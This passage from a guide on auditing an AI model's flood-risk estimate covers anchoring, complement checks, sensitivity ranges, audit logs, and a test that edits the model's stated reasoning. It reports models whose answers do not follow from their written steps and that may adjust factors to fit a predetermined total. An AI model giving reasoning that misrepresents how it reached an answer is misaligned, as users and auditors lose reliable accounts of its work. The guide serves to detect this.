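The question should leave out the earlier numbers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several experiments in which a number in the prompt pulled a model's estimate towards it, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce this effect. Asking in the original chat may also raise the model's confidence in its earlier answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were more confident in their own, by an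 average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

Suppose the assistant answers 5%. In log-odds that is −2.944, compared with −3.999 for 1.8%, a gap of about 1.05. Whatever the true chance is, the errors of the two figures must add up to at least 1.05, so at least one of them is wrong. But the gap doesn't show which:

- If the true chance is 1.8%, all of the error is in the direct answer.
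- If it is 5%, all of the error is in the chain.
- If it is 3%, each figure is off by about half the gap.
- If it is 10%, both figures are too low.

Users have no general rule for which figure to trust, because the answer varied by model in Potash's test. Potash also found that larger gaps went with larger errors, but that finding comes from items with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so it may not hold for a risk of a few percent. At that level, a tendency to round to 5% could produce much of the gap.

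The two figures also measure different things, since the 1.8% covers only one route. The direct answer of 5% is only 0.23 lower in log-odds than the 6.2% from step 3. The 1.8% looks like the worse of the two original figures, based mainly on the river records and the missing routes. The agreement between 5% and 6.2% adds only a little evidence, because the same model supplied the direct answer and the guesses about the pump and the damage.

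### 5. Change the wording and ask for the complement

The homeowner asks the direct question again in two new chats, worded differently, and gets 4% and 6%. In another chat, the homeowner asks how likely the house is to get through the winter without such a flood, and the assistant answers 97%. That implies a flood risk of 3%, so the original estimate of 5% is two-thirds higher. Adding 5% and 97% gives 102%, which makes the discrepancy look small. For a small risk, it is therefore better to convert the complement into a risk and compare the two risks than to check the sum.

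Li and colleagues took some precautions that are easy to copy. They asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question. They checked separately for the effect of double negatives. They also asked the Jev model every question twice to learn how much its answers varied when nothing had changed. Their 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents, so such checks would take the homeowner some time but very little money.

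Asking a model for the probability that a claim is false often reveals more than rewording the claim. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three small open models. The mismatch between the probabilities for a claim and its opposite was two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing the claim. They also caution that a model that always answers 50% passes this check perfectly.

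Larger systems have the same problem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the news. Its forecasts for an event and for that event not happening had a mean squared mismatch of 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by 6.6% and made related forecasts more consistent. When a language model with no special training reconciled the forecasts, they became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score rose by 4.0%. The homeowner should therefore average the four answers, which gives 4.5%, rather than ask the assistant to make them agree.

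Asking for several estimates in one reply is a poor shortcut. In one example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a model gave five weighted estimates between 0.5% and 5%. Their average was 1.925%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%. The five estimates are not independent, because the model generated each one with the earlier ones in its context. On problems with known answers, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

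### 6. Change one factor and let the model continue

This test checks whether the model derived the 1.8% from its written steps. The homeowner takes the original chain, changes the river factor from 0.30 to 0.60, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the total follows from the steps, it doubles to 3.6%. If it stays at 1.8%, something else determined it.

The homeowner should also check whether the model lowers a later factor to compensate. A pump factor of 0.13, for example, would bring the total back to 1.9%.

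Typing "assume 0.60 for the river" into the chat would mostly test whether the assistant follows instructions. In the strict version of the test, the model's own reply has to begin with the edited text. Anthropic's developer documentation calls this "prefill" and notes that the request fails on models that don't support it. The homeowner could run the test on an open model, but the result would apply only to that model.

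The closest published experiment is in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited checklists and other intermediate results that determine a model's answer by a fixed rule. In one task, for example, the answer was a chemistry grade equal to the weighted sum of true-or-false checklist items. All 12 models were open, and the researchers switched off any reasoning mode. The largest model's grade matched its own checklist in 83% of cases, but its grades matched the checklist both before and after the edit in only 70%. When the task was to trace a short computer program, the figures were 74% and 16%. The second figure is probably so low because the model could work out the result from the program and ignore the trace.

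Telling the model more firmly to follow the edited steps helped little. In most cases, the gap nearly disappeared when the model passed the steps to a tool that computed the answer, which is another reason to do the multiplication in code.

A total of 3.6% would be good evidence, but not proof, that the model calculated the total from the factors. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), a standard test that edits the text gave a faithfulness score of 88.2%, 11.4 points higher than a test that changed the model's internal numbers. The original factors could also have been chosen to fit a predetermined total. Editing the chain and rerunning the model takes some programming and a few dozen runs, including some with the chain unchanged to measure how much the total varies anyway.

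### 7. Report a range and the factor that matters most

The homeowner now gives each input a plausible range and recalculates the total with that input at its low and high ends, keeping the other inputs fixed. The ranges for the storm and the river are approximate 95% intervals from the 40 winters of records, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Value | Range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
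| River overtops its bank, given a storm | 0.39 | 0.20–0.61 | 3.7%–9.2% |
| Pump fails | 0.40 | 0.15–0.70 | 4.1%–8.9% |
| Severe storm | 0.45 | 0.31–0.60 | 4.6%–8.0% |
| Large loss, pump failed | 0.60 | 0.40–0.80 | 4.9%–7.7% |
| Large loss, pump running | 0.10 | 0.05–0.20 | 5.7%–7.3% |
| Burst pipe causes a large loss | 0.01 | 0.005–0.02 | 5.8%–7.3% |

The total is most sensitive to the river factor, even though that factor comes from records, because only 18 of the winters had a severe storm. If the uncertainties are independent, they combine to a range of roughly 3% to 13%, which is entirely above the original 1.8%. A longer record from the same river would narrow the range more than a better guess about the damage. The homeowner can report a risk of about 6%, with that range, and add that it depends mostly on how often the river overtops its bank in a storm.

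This takes half an hour with a spreadsheet, but the range doesn't allow for a route that nobody listed. It may also be too narrow if the assistant supplied the guesses. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to estimate quantities such as the year's shortage of silver, giving ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's 61.5%. Those quantities became known within months, but nobody will ever observe the pump's true chance of failure, so the homeowner can't check in the same way whether a range was too narrow.

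### Checks that need more than a chat window

Anyone can carry out steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 with an assistant and a spreadsheet. Step 2 also needs records, which are often public for storms and rivers but rarely for basement pumps. The strict version of step 6 needs a model that will continue an edited reply. An auditor would need the developer's logs to compare the steps the model shows with its hidden reasoning. The seven steps cannot establish that events given a 6% chance happen about 6% of the time, because that would take hundreds of recorded outcomes.

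### What a tool should save

An auditor can't repeat a commercial assistant's answer exactly. Jhang recorded the requested model and settings for every call, but could not fully see the providers' instructions to the model, sampling settings or random seeds. A saved transcript is therefore the only reliable evidence of what the assistant wrote.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a chronological record in which later changes are detectable, and which connects technical details to the people responsible. One format described in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) does this by storing in each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the record should include the data available at the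 time, the thresholds applied and any human override. For an estimate like the one for the basement, a tool should save:

- the exact question, including the $10,000 threshold, the dates that count as "this winter" and the evidence that would settle whether the flood happened
- every prompt and full reply, with the time, including failed attempts and answers the user discarded
- the model and version requested, the version the provider reported, the settings, and whether search, memory or other tools were on
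- each factor with its conditions and range, marked as recorded, calculated or guessed
- a copy of the data behind each recorded factor, such as the 40 winters of gauge readings, since a web page can change
- the code, its inputs and its output
- the other routes considered, with the reason for including or rejecting each one
- every change a person made, with the old value, the new value, the person's name and the reason
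- the decision that relied on the estimate, and the risk level at which it would have been different
- what happened afterwards at each step, including whether the storm came, the river overtopped its bank and the pump failed, even if the basement stayed dry
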